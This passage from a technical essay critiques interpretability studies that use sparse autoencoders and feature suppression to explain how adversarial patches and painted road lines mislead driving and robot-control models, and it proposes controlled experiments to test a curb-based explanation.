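Attribution patching can miss important features because it is an approximation. Suppose an output equals a feature's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the activation is 3 and its average is 0, the gradient at 3 is zero, so the attribution patching estimate is also zero. But replacing the activation with its average would lower the output from 1 to 0. The feature would therefore be left out of the exact test despite its effect.

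They then set three features to zero in all scenes. One of them, feature 177, had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The overall NAVSIM driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The original planner had scored 0.524 before inserting the autoencoder lowered its score, so the gain over the original planner was 0.069.

| Component of the score | Autoencoder only | Three features removed |
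|---|---|---|
| Stays on drivable area | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Keeps to the correct driving direction | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Keeps a safe time to collision | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Progress along the route | 0.64 | 0.54 |

Removing the features was an intervention, so it did cause the change. It is less clear that these particular features caused the errors. The planner made less progress, and a more cautious planner will have fewer collisions and leave the road less often, whatever made it cautious. Motzkus and Bernhard report no comparison with removing three randomly chosen features.

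Their results suggest that the comparison is needed. With nothing removed, the driving score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 across five autoencoders of the same basic type but different sizes, a wider spread than the gain from removing the three features. Replacing the planner's activations with the largest autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of them was enough to beat the original planner. The score seems sensitive to almost any disturbance in this layer. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the appropriate controls for an image classifier, which are to suppress a random feature and to run the autoencoder without suppressing anything.

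Motzkus and Bernhard also do not establish what feature 177 represents, though they measured its effect, which Boloor and colleagues did not do for the interpretation they proposed. Even a well-supported label can mislead. Several features responded to a car ahead, and one of them strongly influenced the head for traffic lights. The researchers suggest that the planner learned to treat a car close ahead as a sign of a traffic light because cars often wait close together at lights. Similarly, a feature that responds to curbs could affect steering because curbs went with left-hand bends in training, even if the network is not steering to avoid curbs.

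They also found that, in an example scene, the most active features differed considerably from those that contributed most to the chosen path. This is further reason to doubt that the 200 strongest activations in the fifth block are the ones that matter for steering.

### A patch on a robot's camera image

A limited search in October 2026 found no study that patches or suppresses internal features to explain how an adversarial pattern affects a driving model. The closest study is *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), which is about models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions.

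The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on ordinary runs, then switched an adversarial patch on and off and looked for the feature whose activation followed the patch most closely. They suppressed this feature either constantly or only when a separate detector reported a patch. The table gives the share of tasks completed by π0.5, one of the two models. An interval is ten consecutive frames with the patch visible.

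| Patch | No suppression | Only when detected | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| Optimised, 3 intervals | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| Optimised, 10 intervals | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| Optimised, entire run | 12.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| Picture of a gripper, 3 intervals | 30.4% | 46.4% | 0% |
| Picture of a gripper, 10 intervals | 4.4% | 33.6% | 0% |

Suppression undid little of the damage from the optimised patch. With 500 runs per figure, the gain of 6.4 points for ten intervals is just outside the margin of error, and the gain for three intervals is well within it. Suppressing the selected feature helped more than suppressing random ones, although some random features helped too. When the patch stayed in view for the entire run, suppression made results worse. A feature can therefore follow a patch closely yet account for only a small part of the damage.

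The constant suppression column shows that the feature is also useful in ordinary operation. Anyone who suppresses a supposed curb feature therefore has to check how the network drives on an unmarked road, where it may depend on that feature.

The gripper patch was an ordinary picture of a robot gripper that nobody had optimised, yet it did more damage than the optimised patch. The model may have confused it with the robot's own gripper, which would mean that a pattern's resemblance to real things matters. But Horiba and colleagues didn't measure task success with an unrelated picture of the same size, so the damage could also have come from covering part of the view with any detailed object.

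### Building new inputs from a suspected feature

A correct explanation should also predict the effect of inputs that nobody has tried. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of an image classifier this way. They used an image generator to produce patches that made the classifier label bees as flies. The patches contained coloured circles, so the researchers guessed that the classifier would also label a bee with coloured balls as a fly. To test this, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier's label changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

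A copy-and-paste attack, such as pasting a photograph of a traffic light into the scene, tests an explanation better than the original optimised patch does. The patch may contain hidden details that cause the classifier's error, while the photograph contains no details optimised against the classifier.

However, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects for most attacks and showed only the six images, out of 50, in which the pasted object worked best. Even if an object raised and lowered the model's confidence at random, the best six would look convincing. The researchers call the evaluation a proof of concept. Bees and flies also look similar, and *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) notes that these attacks are much easier between related classes. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell,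 2022) later automated the search, reproduced attacks from earlier papers and found hundreds more. Because the search involves so many attempts, each explanation needs to be confirmed on new images.

Success shows that people understood the classifier well enough to predict a mistake, but not that the classifier represents traffic lights, since any bright circles might have the same effect. Failure is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or the pasted object may have the wrong size, colour or surroundings. The 2021 study also tested pasting in a picture from the target class, and the classifier then gave that class an average confidence of only 0.24%. At that size, a photograph of a fly had almost no effect on the classifier, even though it closely resembles a fly to a person.

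The equivalent test for the painted lines is to put a flat image of the town's own curb into the simulated lane, along with a shuffled version in the same colours. If only the intact image made the car turn, looking like a curb would be enough to cause the failure, though the black lines might still work in another way. If neither image had any effect, the curb explanation would lose some support, but the network might recognise a curb only when there is a sidewalk behind it.

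### An internal test of the curb explanation

A full test needs the 2017 imitation network, the simulator and a sparse autoencoder trained on the fifth block. The autoencoder would treat each position in the block separately, so a feature could be active at a curb's location.

The autoencoder must first preserve the behaviour being studied. With it in place, the steering should still be close to +0.58 on the unmarked bend and −0.18 with the lines. If the lines no longer turned the car, the autoencoder would have filtered out the effect the experimenter wants to explain. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports this kind of check on an image model. Its autoencoders may have removed some of the adversarial noise, but the model still misclassified most of the altered images.

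To find curb features, the experimenter renders many street views with and without the curb and calculates for each feature

Cⱼ = average of [ zⱼ(with curb) − zⱼ(without curb) ]

A feature that detects edges in general would also score high. The experimenter therefore repeats the calculation with shadows, tar seams and lane markings at the same position and slope, and keeps only features that respond much more to curbs. The experimenter should then check these features on frames that weren't used to select them.

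Next, the experimenter shows the network harmful and harmless lines with the same painted area, from the same car positions. The deconvolution study lacked this comparison. Neighbouring patterns in the sweep make good pairs if one caused a crash and the other didn't. But some crashes will have depended on tiny differences, so a comparison across all 375 double-line patterns would be more reliable.

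Then the experimenter suppresses the curb features in the painted frame and measures how much of the steering recovers:

R = (s_suppressed + 0.18) / (0.58 + 0.18)

If the steering returns to +0.39, R is 75%. Interpreting that figure requires three more measurements. Suppressing random features that are equally active on the lines shows how much recovery any disturbance produces. Suppressing the curb features on the unmarked bend shows whether ordinary driving depends on them. Suppressing them on the left-hand bend, near a real curb, shows whether the network steers away from curbs at all.

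| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| No feature responds more to curbs than to other edges | The curb explanation loses much of its support, although another layer or a better autoencoder might contain such a feature |
| Curb features respond equally to harmful and harmless lines | Resemblance to a curb doesn't explain why only some lines cause crashes |
| They respond more to harmful lines, but suppressing them hardly changes the steering | The lines resemble a curb to the network, but this doesn't turn the car, or other features take over |
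| Suppression restores the right turn, and so does suppressing random features | The steering is sensitive to any disturbance in this layer, which is no evidence about curbs |
| Only suppressing the curb features restores the right turn, but it has no effect near real curbs | These features cause the failure, but the network doesn't use them to avoid curbs |
| Only suppressing the curb features restores the right turn, and it also weakens steering away from real curbs | Strong support for the curb explanation on this bend |

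Suppressing features cannot reveal a failure caused by missing features. If the paint hides the yellow line, the features for that line become inactive, so there is nothing to suppress. Instead, the experimenter has to raise them to their values from the unmarked road. Suppose this recovers 40% of the steering and suppressing the curb features recovers another 40%. Both explanations would then be partly right, and making both changes at once would show whether their effects add together.

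The final measurement is in closed loop, with the suppression active in every frame while the car drives. Horiba and colleagues' result for a patch that never left the view suggests that recovery in a single frame may not prevent the crash. The experimenter should also test the same suppression on harmless patterns and unmarked roads, because a network without its curb features might avoid the painted-line crash but drive into a real curb on the next bend.
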